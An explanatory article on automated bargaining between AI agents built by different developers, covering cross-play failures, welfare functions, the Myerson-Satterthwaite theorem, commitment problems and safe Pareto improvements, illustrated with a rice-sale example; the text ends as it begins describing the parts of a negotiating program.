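# Bargaining between AI agents built on different models

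## What bargaining between separately built agents involves

Automated negotiation uses software to settle the terms of a deal on behalf of people or organisations. Researchers have worked on it since at least the 1990s. Today the software is often an AI agent, a program that runs on a trained network and acts with little supervision. When both sides delegate to agents, the two may well come from different builders. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give the example of self-driving cars of different brands that have to coordinate closely enough to travel in convoy. Agents that buy and sell also have to coordinate, but their interests conflict over money.

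*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) introduces its experiments with a simple case. A buyer can get a kilogram of rice on the open market for $2, and a seller can sell one there for $1. Any price between the two is better than the market price for both, so their agents ought to reach a deal.

Two agents may fail to reach a deal that both their owners would have accepted. In the protocol that Miceli-Barone and colleagues use, both agents name a price at the same time in each round. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. If six rounds pass without a match, there is no sale. Suppose the seller's agent opens at $1.90 and comes down five cents a round, while the buyer's agent opens at $1.10 and goes up five cents a round. In the sixth round they are at $1.65 and $1.35, so both owners have to go back to the market, though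 both would have preferred a deal at $1.50.

### The terms of the problem

The person or organisation an agent bargains for is its principal. Each principal in the rice case has a reservation price, the worst price it would accept: $2 for the buyer and $1 for the seller. Negotiation researchers call the range between these prices the zone of possible agreement. Its width is the surplus, the total gain a deal creates for the two sides, which is $1 for the rice. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a study of language models as negotiators, the seller's reservation price is $225,000 and the buyer's is $235,000, so the surplus is $10,000 and the midpoint of the zone is $230,000.

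The disagreement point is what each side gets if the agents make no deal. Here, each side would trade on the open market instead, and since the limits already reflect the market, neither side would gain anything. The disagreement point depends on the alternatives outside the negotiation. If another shop starts selling rice at $1.60, the buyer's limit falls to $1.60 and the surplus shrinks to 60 cents, even though the rice and the seller haven't changed.

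An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one side better off without making the other worse off. Sales at $1.50 and $1.05 are both Pareto-optimal, because every cent one side gains from a different price is a cent the other loses. Ending without a sale is not, so Pareto-optimality rules out a breakdown but doesn't determine the price. It is harder to achieve in deals with several terms, because two agents can reach an agreement when a different one would have been better for both. For example, they might agree to a late delivery when an earlier date at a slightly higher price would have suited both better.

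*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the principals have conflicting preferences. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own alone.) Choosing which side of the road to drive on doesn't qualify, because it has several good solutions but nobody minds which one is chosen. The Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example in research on cooperation, doesn't qualify either, because it has a conflict of interest but only one outcome that everyone would recognise as cooperative. In a bargaining problem, an agent instructed to "cooperate" over the rice still doesn't know which price to propose. An even split at $1.50 looks natural, and a well-known formula, the Nash bargaining solution, gives the same price,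 but other defensible rules can pick other deals when the two sides' positions are less symmetrical.

### What can differ between two agents

Two agents can run on different base models, the trained networks underneath them. One company's agent might use Claude and another's GPT. In work with small networks built for a single game, the corresponding difference is in architecture, meaning the number and kind of layers.

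Agents built on the same base model can also differ in training and instructions. Two firms may license the same model, and one may train it further on its own sales records while the other only writes a page of instructions.

Finally, each agent has a game model, its own picture of the options, the payoffs and the other side's aims. The phrase "different models" can mean different base models or different game models, and one does not imply the other. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran negotiations between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in which one copy's instructions contained both reservation prices and the other's contained only a range for its opponent's. The agents shared a base model but had different game models. Conversely, rival firms' agents could run on different base models and work from the same published price list.

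Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, a working paper on how agents could agree on a shared picture of the game before they bargain, allows for explicit game models and for models that are only implicit in the behaviour of a network nobody can read directly. He adds that two agents may form different models from the same dataset because they estimate in different ways. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, an essay on AI systems that separate developers release into the same world, notes that agents might also treat their encounter as different games. For example, a seller's agent may treat a rice sale as a one-off while the buyer's agent treats it as the first of fifty weekly purchases.

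### Where a bargaining strategy comes from

The five-cent rule above is a hand-specified strategy. A person wrote down what the agent does in each round, and anyone who reads the rule can predict the next offer.

A reinforcement learner gets its strategy from trial and reward. Its designers choose a reward, such as the seller's margin in cents, and let the program negotiate many times. Its early offers are close to random. An algorithm then adjusts the program so that offers that earned more reward become more likely in similar positions. *Cooperative Agents*, a course unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes the simplest version, in which the learner plays a hundred or a thousand games against a fixed opponent with different policies and keeps the policy that earned the highest reward. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that determines the agent's next action from everything it has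 observed so far.

What a bargaining agent learns depends heavily on whom it practises against. A seller's agent that trains with a buyer who always gives in during the last round will learn to wait for the last round. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to make offers and another to accept or refuse them. Their opponents included hand-written agents that concede based on how much time has passed, others that respond to the other side's behaviour, and the networks themselves.

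A language-model agent starts with habits from its training. Its base model learned to continue text by training on a huge body of writing, some of it about haggling and sales, and later training shaped how it responds to requests. The operator then adds a prompt, which in the experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues gives the agent its role, the item, its reservation price, some information about the opponent's price, a persona and the rules. The model returns a message and a choice to offer, accept or reject. How fast the agent concedes depends mostly on its earlier training, so its strategy is learned even if none of that training was aimed at bargaining. Developers can train the model further with profit as the reward, as the same researchers did in a second set of experiments. They can also write a full concession schedule into the prompt, which makes the strategy largely hand-specified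 again.

Many of these agents are static, meaning they stop learning before they meet a real counterpart, so releasing one is a kind of commitment. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, compares this to a house sale described by the economist Thomas Schelling. A buyer's representative has authority to pay at most $16,000, and his board cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this, the buyer gets the house at that price, unless the seller has already committed to accepting no less than $19,000, in which case there is no sale. A trained policy can have a limit of this kind without anyone having chosen it.

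Experience seldom pins down a single strategy. Many would have earned about the same reward in training, and whatever tips the learner towards one of them is its inductive bias. A cooperative inductive bias is a feature of the architecture, the objective or the training that tips it towards cooperative strategies. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) puts one into the objective. It borrows a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal results and turns it into a reward. For two players with gains x and y, the first player's reward becomes

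x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

where α sets the penalty for being behind and β the penalty for being ahead. Take β = 0.6. A seller's agent that gets $1.70 for the rice gains 70 cents against the buyer's 30, and its reward is 0.70 − 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.46. An even split would have given it 0.50, so training now pushes it towards the even split.

The training data can have a similar effect. A reinforcement learner's data are the games it plays, so choosing its partners means choosing its data. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained sequence models, which take in the history of play so far, against a diverse mix of co-players. The agents learned to adapt to a partner within a single game, which made them vulnerable to extortion. Because each could then put pressure on the other, they came to cooperate, without any built-in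 assumption about how the other side learns.

### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play, agents train together or one agent plays copies of itself. The method has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In cross-play, the two agents trained separately or run on different base models, as when two firms' agents meet for the first time.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game of ten levers to show why good results in self-play are a poor guide to how agents will do with unfamiliar partners. Two players each pull a lever without communicating, and they score a point if they choose the same one. Agents that train together soon settle on one lever and score every time. Agents from another training run have probably settled on a different lever, and unfamiliar partners who choose at random match one time in ten. If one lever is worth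 only 0.9 points, unfamiliar partners could both choose it because it is different and be sure of scoring 0.9, while guessing among the other nine is worth about 0.11 on average. Self-play does not find this solution, because partners who train together can always get the full point. The loss can also be large in more complex games. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum of 25 points, agents produced by one standard training method averaged 23.97 with their training partner and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method.

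Those players at least wanted the same thing. Bargainers can settle into conventions that favour opposite sides, and *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* points out that this can happen even if two teams each train their agents to be "fair". Suppose developer A's agents have learned that rice sells for $1.70 and developer B's that it sells for $1.30. Among themselves, both groups always trade. A's seller asks B's buyer for $1.70, gets a bid of $1.30, and there is no sale. B's seller asks A's buyer for $1.30, gets a bid of $1.70, and they trade at the midpoint of $1.50. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score as the average over both ways of exchanging partners:

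XP(A, B) = ½ · [ J(A's seller, B's buyer) + J(B's seller, A's buyer) ]

If J is the two sides' combined gain, the score here is the average of $0 and $1, or 50 cents, compared with $1 in self-play. The difference between the scores indicates how much the agents depend on conventions that only their training partners share.

Agents paired in cross-play can differ slightly or greatly. Most researchers studying this kind of coordination have varied only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run. Wolski and colleagues also varied the architecture and coding details, and they found that agents from different implementations scored about as well together as agents from the same one. All their agents used one learning algorithm in one game with a shared reward. These conditions are very different from a negotiation between two companies that chose their methods independently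 and disagree about the price.

With language models, self-play usually means two copies of one model. The copies may never have practised bargaining together, but they share the same habits, so their results are also weak evidence of how the model would bargain with another developer's agent.

### Measuring the outcome

Studies of agent bargaining usually report one or more of four measures. The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. The share of surplus realised is the two sides' combined gain as a fraction of the largest combined gain available. The division of the surplus is how much of it each side took, and the time to agreement is normally counted in rounds. Three versions of the rice negotiation, all with the opening prices of $1.90 and $1.10 and a limit of six rounds, show how the measures can diverge.

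| Seller comes down by | Buyer goes up by | Result | Surplus realised | Seller's gain / buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents a round | 10 cents a round | $1.50 in round 5 | 100% | 50 / 50 cents |
| 5 cents a round | 15 cents a round | $1.70 in round 5 | 100% | 70 / 30 cents |
| 5 cents a round | 5 cents a round | no deal | 0% | 0 / 0 cents |

The deals at $1.50 and $1.70 differ only in how they divide the surplus. Tests of real agents also show that a high deal rate can accompany an uneven division. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five off-the-shelf models, between 97.5 and 100 percent of negotiations ended in a deal, whatever information the agents had. Yet when the seller's agent knew both reservation prices and the buyer's agent knew only a range, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 left about 70 percent of the surplus with the buyer and 29 percent with the seller. (The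 two shares add up to the agreement rate of 98.8 percent, because a deal always realises the whole surplus when price is the only issue.) *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark designed to measure more than the deal rate, scores the share of the surplus that one side wins. In one of its negotiations, the seller's limit was 43.6 and the buyer's was 72.7. Gemma 4 31B, as the seller, lowered its price from 75 to 68 and closed in the second round, which gave it (68 − 43.6) / (72.7 − 43.6), or about 84 percent of the surplus.

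A principal may reasonably prefer the agent with the lower agreement rate. If a seller's goods cost $1 each, an agent that closes all 100 sales at $1.01 makes a total profit of $1. One that closes 80 at $1.60 and loses the other 20 makes $48, though it leaves a fifth of the joint surplus unrealised.

Delay can go unnoticed in the same way. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, reports that language-model agents reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and realised 95.4 percent of the surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for a benchmark of ideally rational bargainers. Once the value lost to delay is deducted, the agents kept 66.2 percent of the surplus, compared with 96.4 percent for the benchmark.

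Sometimes the right result is no deal. If the buyer could get the rice elsewhere for 90 cents, no price would suit both sides, and an agent would be right to walk away. *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation tests for language models, states the rule that a negotiator should not accept less than its best outside option is worth. An agreement rate that includes such cases counts bad contracts as successes, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* checks separately for contracts that a rational party would have refused. Miceli-Barone and colleagues avoid the problem by always drawing a buyer's limit above the seller's, so every failure to agree in their data is a loss to both sides.

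## Theory: why agents miss deals that both prefer

Two agents may fail to agree on a sale that would benefit both principals because they negotiate poorly, but game theorists have found other reasons that apply even to agents that calculate perfectly. The agents may have committed themselves to incompatible demands, or they may follow different ideas of a fair deal. They may also have different information, or understand the game they are in differently.

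### Incompatible demands

Both sides prefer any price between $1 and $2 for the rice to no sale. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that this range makes a price hard to settle. At any price within it, at least one side would have accepted a worse one, and the other side knows this, so neither can convincingly claim to have reached its limit.

A bargainer can get around this by making itself unable to give way, like the house buyer whose representative could pay at most $16,000. In another version of Schelling's example, the buyer values the house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But if they bargain by letter, the seller may sign a binding offer of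 $19,000 before the buyer's $16,000 offer arrives. Then there is no sale, even if a price in between would have suited both.

Such commitments hold only as long as the people behind them refuse to lift them. The seller of the house could pay the third party a small sum to release the buyer from his bet, and a seller who can reach someone with authority over the buyer's agent may be able to get a price limit raised. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a case in which no one can lift the commitments. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. Each takes time to verify what the other has done, so both may be locked in before either learns of the other's commitment.

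The mathematician John Nash reduced this kind of situation to a single-move game, the Nash demand game, in which both players name the share they want at the same time. If the shares add up to no more than the whole, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. With the rice's $1 surplus, demands of 50 and 50 cents are an equilibrium, because a player that asked for less would get less and one that asked for more would lose the deal. Demands of 70 and 30, or 30 and 70, are equilibria for the same reason. It is even an equilibrium for both players to demand the whole dollar, since neither can gain by asking for less.

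An agent that is unsure what the other will demand can have good reason to risk a breakdown. Suppose two agents are splitting a dollar, the only possible demands are 60 and 40 cents, and each agent thinks the other has a one-in-four chance of demanding 60. Demanding 40 earns 40 cents for certain, while demanding 60 earns 45 cents on average. So both demand 60, and both get nothing. Each agent was wrong about the other, but talks can break down even when both agents' beliefs are correct. If each demands 60 one time in three, either demand earns 40 cents on average, so neither agent can do better by changing its strategy. The talks then break down one time in nine.

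The best reply is that real bargainers can usually make another offer. In the alternating-offers model, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, the two sides take turns to propose a division and there is no last round. Each round of delay makes the deal worth less. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the fractions of the value that players 1 and 2 keep after one round's delay, and let x₁ and x₂ be the shares they take when it is their turn to propose. A player accepts any offer at least as good as what it would get by refusing and proposing next, so the proposer offers exactly that much:

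1 − x₁ = δ₂ · x₂ and 1 − x₂ = δ₁ · x₁, which gives x₁ = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

Rubinstein proved that this is the only equilibrium in which neither side relies on threats it would not carry out, and that the players agree on the first offer. If each delay leaves both sides with 90 percent of the value, the first proposer gets about 53 cents of the dollar. Differences in patience have a larger effect than proposing first. *Econ/Game theory question*, an online explanation of the model, describes a building deal worth $500,000 today. A year's delay would reduce it to $400,000 for one party, who is in a hurry to build, but only to $475,000 for the other. The formula gives the patient party 83 percent if it proposes first and 79 percent if it doesn't.

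Bargainers in Rubinstein's model reach a deal without delay because the model assumes that each side knows how much the other loses by waiting and that neither can commit to refusing a reasonable offer. The second assumption fails for an agent whose training has fixed the lowest price it will accept, and the first may fail for agents from separate developers.

### Different rules for a fair deal

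Agents can also fail to agree when neither is trying to gain an advantage over the other. Suppose two developers each want their agent to choose a fair deal. Each picks a welfare function, which scores outcomes by combining both sides' payoffs, and trains its agent to aim for the highest-scoring outcome. Stastny and colleagues describe four such functions and a small game in which the functions conflict.

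In each round of the game, two agents choose between B and S. If both choose B, the first agent gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0, which is also the disagreement point. The agents play many rounds, so they can alternate between the two agreements. If both choose B in a fraction p of the rounds and S in the rest, the first agent averages 2 + 2p per round and the second averages 2 − p.

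| Welfare function | What it selects | In this game | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the largest sum of payoffs | 4 + p is largest at p = 1 | (4, 1) |
| Egalitarian | the outcome where the smaller gain is largest | 2 − p is largest at p = 0 | (2, 2) |
| Nash | the largest product of the two gains | (2 + 2p)(2 − p) is largest at p = ½ | (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the Pareto-optimal outcome where the gains have the same ratio as the best gain each side could get | (2 + 2p)/(2 − p) = 4/2 at p = ½ | (3, 1.5) |

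If the first agent is utilitarian and the second egalitarian, the first plays B in every round, the second plays S, and both get nothing. They also get nothing if the roles are reversed, even though each is then aiming for the outcome that is better for the other, so selfishness is not the cause. An agent that follows the Nash rule does only a little better with a utilitarian partner. If it alternates between B and S while its partner always plays B, they match in half the rounds and get average payoffs of 2 and 0.5. Reinforcement learners that Stastny and colleagues trained on this game had the same problem.

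Developers can't avoid the clash by looking up the correct rule, because every rule lacks some property that seems desirable. One such property is that the choice shouldn't depend on the units used to measure payoffs. If we triple all the second agent's payoffs, the two outcomes become (4, 3) and (2, 6). The utilitarian rule switches to (2, 6), and the egalitarian rule now selects a mixture worth 3.6 to each agent. The Nash rule still divides the rounds equally, because tripling one factor of a product doesn't change where the product is largest. This is an advantage when the two principals have no common measure of how much they want something. But under the Nash rule, one side can end up with less when there is more to share. Kalai and Smorodinsky designed their rule to prevent cases of this, but removing options nobody had chosen can change the deal it selects. Stastny and colleagues note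 that experiments on which rule people prefer have been inconclusive.

People from different societies also differ in which splits they consider acceptable. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* cites work by Henrich and colleagues in which average offers were usually 42 to 48 percent among Western students but ranged from 25 to 57 percent across fifteen small-scale societies. Most studies that paired people from different cultures found less cooperation than within one culture. The article treats this as only weak evidence that different norms cause losses, because distrust of strangers could have the same effect.

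Many of the games used to study cooperation don't have this problem because they are symmetric: swapping the players' positions leaves the payoffs unchanged. If an outcome treats both players alike and also gives the highest total, all four rules allow it. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Stastny and colleagues use, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Mutual cooperation treats the players alike and has the lowest total loss, so agents following any of the rules would settle on it. An even split of the rice surplus also meets both conditions, although a utilitarian agent would accept any other price between $1 and $2 just as readily. An agent that cooperates reliably in symmetric games may therefore still fail to cooperate with a differently trained partner when their positions are unequal.

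### Private information

Even without commitments or differences over fairness, agents may miss a deal if each knows only its own side's reservation price. A seller's agent that admits it would accept $1 for the rice may be offered only $1.01, so it has a reason to claim a higher minimum. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no way of organising the negotiation can fully overcome this incentive.

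Their theorem concerns one seller with a single item and one buyer. Each knows what the item is worth to itself, and the two values are independent. As far as each side knows, the other's value could lie anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap, so neither can be sure that a deal is possible. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, unless an outsider pays a subsidy or one side has to take part even when it expects to lose.

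The proof covers every set of rules, including ones that allow many rounds of offers and unlimited conversation. Suppose two agents have equilibrium strategies for a complicated negotiation. A trusted broker could ask each agent for its true value, work out what the strategies would have done with those values, and carry out the result. If an agent could gain by lying to the broker, it could also have gained by departing from its strategy in the original negotiation, so the strategies would not have been in equilibrium. The proof therefore only needs to consider procedures in which both sides report their values honestly.

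A broker can get honest reports by charging the buyer the seller's reported value and paying the seller the buyer's reported value, because neither side can then improve its own price by lying. But each side now collects the whole surplus, so the broker has to pay out an amount equal to the surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated the smallest subsidy that would make every beneficial sale possible. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this subsidy averages 1/6 per negotiation. The average surplus is also 1/6, so no cheaper scheme exists in that case. When the two ranges overlap only partly, a subsidy smaller than the average surplus can be enough.

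Without a subsidy, the agents have to miss some deals. Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied a sealed-bid procedure that works like a single round of the protocol in the rice example, with trade at the midpoint. Suppose again that both values are uniform between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, a seller with value v₁ and a buyer with value v₂ choose

ask = ⅔ v₁ + ¼ and bid = ⅔ v₂ + 1/12

The seller asks for more than the item is worth to it because a higher ask raises the price if a sale goes through, though it also makes a sale less likely. Bids in this equilibrium are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4, so an ask of a leads to a sale with probability proportional to ¾ − a, at an average price of (3a + ¾)/4. The seller's expected gain is largest when a = ⅔ v₁ + ¼, and a similar calculation gives the buyer's bid.

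The bid reaches the ask only if v₂ − v₁ is at least ¼. With values of 0.40 and 0.80, the seller asks for about 0.52, the buyer bids about 0.62, and they trade. With values of 0.40 and 0.60, the ask is still 0.52 but the bid is only 0.48, so they miss a deal worth 0.20. Overall, a sale happens with probability 9/32 and is worth ½ on average, for an expected surplus of 9/64, or about 0.141. If the agents made every beneficial deal, a sale would happen half the time and be worth ⅓ on average, for an expected surplus of ⅙, or about 0.167. So they close only 56 percent of the beneficial deals but realise 84 percent of the surplus, because the deals they miss are each worth less than ¼. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure could give these two traders a higher expected surplus, so we can't conclude from a low agreement rate alone that agents bargained badly.

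When the theorem's assumptions don't hold, a fixed price can produce every beneficial sale. If everyone knows that the seller's value is below $1 and the buyer's is above $2, a price of $1.50 always works. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example in which the ranges overlap but only a few values are possible. The seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a posted price of 2 produces every beneficial sale. Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, found that having more buyers and sellers reduces the loss from missed sales, so a large marketplace of agents may do better than isolated pairs.

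Doubts about whether AI agents would play an equilibrium matter less than one might expect. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) replaces equilibrium players with ones that think only a limited number of steps ahead, and much of the original analysis still holds in outline.

Agents could also prove their limits instead of just stating them. Schelling observed that a true claim is easier to support than a false one, for example with audited accounts. An agent might similarly show a signed copy of its instructions. That would remove the uncertainty, but a seller's agent that proved its limit was $1 would weaken its bargaining position, so the seller might prefer to keep the limit secret and lose an occasional sale.

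### Different pictures of the game

Agents that correctly apply the same rule for dividing the gains can still propose different prices if their game models differ. Suppose both follow the Nash rule, but a shop has started selling rice at $1.60 and only the buyer's agent has noticed. The seller's agent still puts the buyer's limit at $2 and proposes $1.50. The buyer's agent proposes $1.30, halfway between $1 and $1.60.

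Clifton suggests that agents agree on a description of the game before they bargain over the result, and calls this collaborative game specification. Each agent starts with its own model of the game, which its developer might have to extract from the network. The agents report their models to each other, and each checks whether the other's report is close enough to its own. If both accept, they combine the reports, for example by averaging them, and apply an agreed solution to the combined game. If either refuses, both act as they would have without the procedure.

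Clifton illustrates this with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and can either swerve or drive on. A crash is worst for both, and the good outcomes are those in which exactly one driver swerves. Each agent receives a slightly inaccurate copy of the payoffs, works out which of these two outcomes has the higher total, and plays its part in that outcome. Because the errors are independent, a quarter of the time each agent concludes that it should drive on, and they crash. If they reported their copies honestly and averaged them, they would work from the same numbers and never crash.

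But an agent that expects its partner to average the reports has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the buyer's agent honestly estimates the market price of rice at $1.90 and the seller's agent at $2.10, for an average of $2. If the seller's agent reports $2.50 instead, the average rises to $2.20. The buyer's agent can protect itself by refusing any report more than 30 cents from its own estimate, but honest estimates will sometimes differ by more than that. The agents then fail to agree on a model even though neither has lied. Clifton accepts these failures because, in equilibrium, agents have to refuse some of the time to discourage exaggeration.

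Clifton also points out that a shared model doesn't guarantee a deal, because the agents still have to choose one outcome of the game they have agreed on, and conflict can be part of an equilibrium in that game. The method also won't help much if only one developer trains its agent to use it. He describes it partly as an inductive bias, since it steers training towards strategies that cope with differences between models. How much this helps in practice would depend on whether the agents' training resembled the situations they later meet.

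### Conditional commitments

Software agents can show each other their code, and people have no easy equivalent. One agent's commitment can then depend on the other's. This suggests an objection to the pessimistic results. A capable agent could commit to "I demand 60 cents, unless you have made a demand that clashes with mine", and one might expect two such agents always to find a deal.

Conditional commitments solve some problems, such as a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma described in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), where each player submits a program that can read the other's code. One such program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither gains by submitting anything else. But if two developers write even slightly different versions, both programs defect. A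 more robust program cooperates outright 1 percent of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. The simulations eventually stop because one of them reaches the 1 percent case, and two such programs always cooperate.

The rice sale is harder, because a program also has to name a price. The seller's program might accept $1.60 from any program that accepts $1.60, while the buyer's does the same at $1.40. Each would cooperate, but only on terms that the other rejects. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may choose an equilibrium slightly better for itself, producing a result that is neither an equilibrium nor good for anyone.

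A clause that makes an agent lower its demand after a clash doesn't necessarily fix this. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that an agent may expect others to exploit such a clause by demanding more. Suppose the buyer's developer can release either a firm agent that always demands 60 cents or a flexible one that demands 60 but falls back to 40 if the demands clash. A seller's agent that reads the flexible program does best by demanding 60, which leaves the buyer with 40. Now suppose the developer believes that 80 percent of sellers' agents would give way to a firm demand and the other 20 percent are firm themselves. The developer then expects the firm agent to earn 48 cents on average, so it looks like the better choice. If the seller's developer reasons the same way, both release firm agents and there is no sale.

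Waiting to see the other side's program first has the same drawback. If an agent is known to wait, the other side has a reason to commit to a high demand, because the waiting agent will probably accept it. So each agent may prefer to commit without looking, even though looking would prevent a breakdown.

Defenders of the optimistic view can answer that capable agents would predict each other well enough to avoid mistakes like the 80 percent estimate. That might be true of agents that have a long shared history or reason in nearly identical ways. But behaviour in small, routine deals may not be a good guide to behaviour in a large one, and two developers can give their agents different starting assumptions that are both reasonable. The argument shows that the ability to make conditional commitments isn't enough to rule out breakdowns, but not that breakdowns are inevitable or even common.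 How often they happen depends on what the agents believe about each other.

Greater transparency could make missed deals either more or less likely. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, explains why using the game of Chicken. A driver who sees the other throw out the steering wheel can swerve in time, but drivers also have more reason to throw out the wheel when the other can see them do it.

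### Safe Pareto improvements

Even if agents can't be sure of avoiding a clash, their principals may be able to make it less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the agents' instructions that never leave any principal worse off, however the agents would have played.

In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each sends a representative to decide whether to demand it. In the original game, both countries have armies, so if both representatives demand the desert, the countries go to war, which is worth −3 to each. The countries then agree to instruct their representatives to leave the armies at home but to choose as if both demanding the desert were still worth −3 to each country. Without armies, that outcome is actually worth 1 to each.

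| Representatives' choices | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same choices. The countries don't need to know what those choices will be, because the only change is that a clash now has a better outcome. The size of the gain does depend on those choices. In the only equilibrium where both representatives use the same strategy, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

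The result assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. Perfectly rational players might well satisfy the second assumption, but a trained network might respond differently to an army and to an unarmed delegation even when its payoffs are identical. Each country's instructions must also apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise, one side could secretly send an army and take the desert. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises, such as never taking certain actions, that are easier to enforce because anyone watching the game can see when a player breaks one.

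The method is attractive for agents from different developers because they don't need to share an idea of fairness. But the owners can disagree about which improvement to use. In the rice case, they might tell their agents to bargain as if a clash meant no sale, but to trade at $1.50 if they clash. Each owner would then gain 50 cents from a clash instead of nothing. A fallback price of $1.60 would also be better for both than no sale, and the seller would prefer it to $1.50, so the owners may end up bargaining over the fallback price.

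Making clashes less harmful can also encourage higher demands. A seller whose agent used to settle for 40 cents might replace it with one that demands 90, knowing that the worst result is now the fallback. The buyer would foresee this and might refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that partly addresses the problem. Under certain conditions, each agent prefers to use the same improvement, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. If both demanded 60 cents, for instance, each would still get at least 40. The conditions include assumptions about the agents' beliefs that researchers at the centre would like to relax or understand better.

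### Agreement among developers

Developers could instead settle some of these questions before they release their agents. Stastny and colleagues suggest that developers could agree on a welfare function and train their agents to follow it. In the game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), agreeing on any one of the four rules would prevent the clash, as long as the agents also took their turns in the same order. Full coordination would be much harder for complex systems, so the researchers call for methods that capture most of the benefit with only a little information exchanged between developers.

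The Center on Long-Term Risk article on coordination explains why developers may find agreement easier than their agents would. Before release, a developer often doesn't know whether its agents will mostly buy or sell, or which rule would earn them more, but it does know that it loses out when bargaining breaks down. Choosing between rules then looks more like choosing which side of the road to drive on. The conflict of interest sharpens once the agents are in use and each side knows which rule favours it.

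Developers would probably have to agree on features of training rather than on the bargaining rule, since people may not be able to read the rule a network has learned. The article mentions the reward structure, the training environment and restrictions on the strategies an agent can learn. A third party might also supply a single bargaining module that many developers adopt because it works well. None of these guarantees compatible behaviour, because even two runs of the same training procedure can produce different rules.

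Choosing a standard is also a bargaining problem, and the timing of releases affects whether developers solve it. If one firm releases its agents well before the others, later entrants have a reason to adapt to them. If firms release at about the same time, each may lock in its own standard before it sees the others'. Releasing new versions gives developers a chance to correct a mismatch, but it can also encourage a firm to accept failed deals in the hope that its rival will change first.

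Some agreements between developers would harm the public. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that firms should generally compete on price, and that cooperation between their pricing algorithms can amount to collusion. A shared rule for dividing the gains between a buyer and a seller is different from an agreement among sellers to keep prices high, but one written mainly by sellers could have much the same effect.

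## Hand-written strategies tested against each other and against learned ones

Two reasonable bargaining strategies can lead to a good deal, an uneven one or none. How this happens is easiest to see when the strategies are written by hand, because the outcome can be calculated from their rules. Researchers have entered many such programs in tournaments since 2010 and have also trained neural networks to bargain against them.

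### The parts of a negotiating program

Chang, following the negotiation researcher Tim Baarslag, divides a negotiating program into three parts. The offer rule determines what the program proposes next, the acceptance rule determines whether it accepts the other side's latest proposal, and the opponent model estimates what the other side wants or how it will behave. Simple programs have no opponent model.

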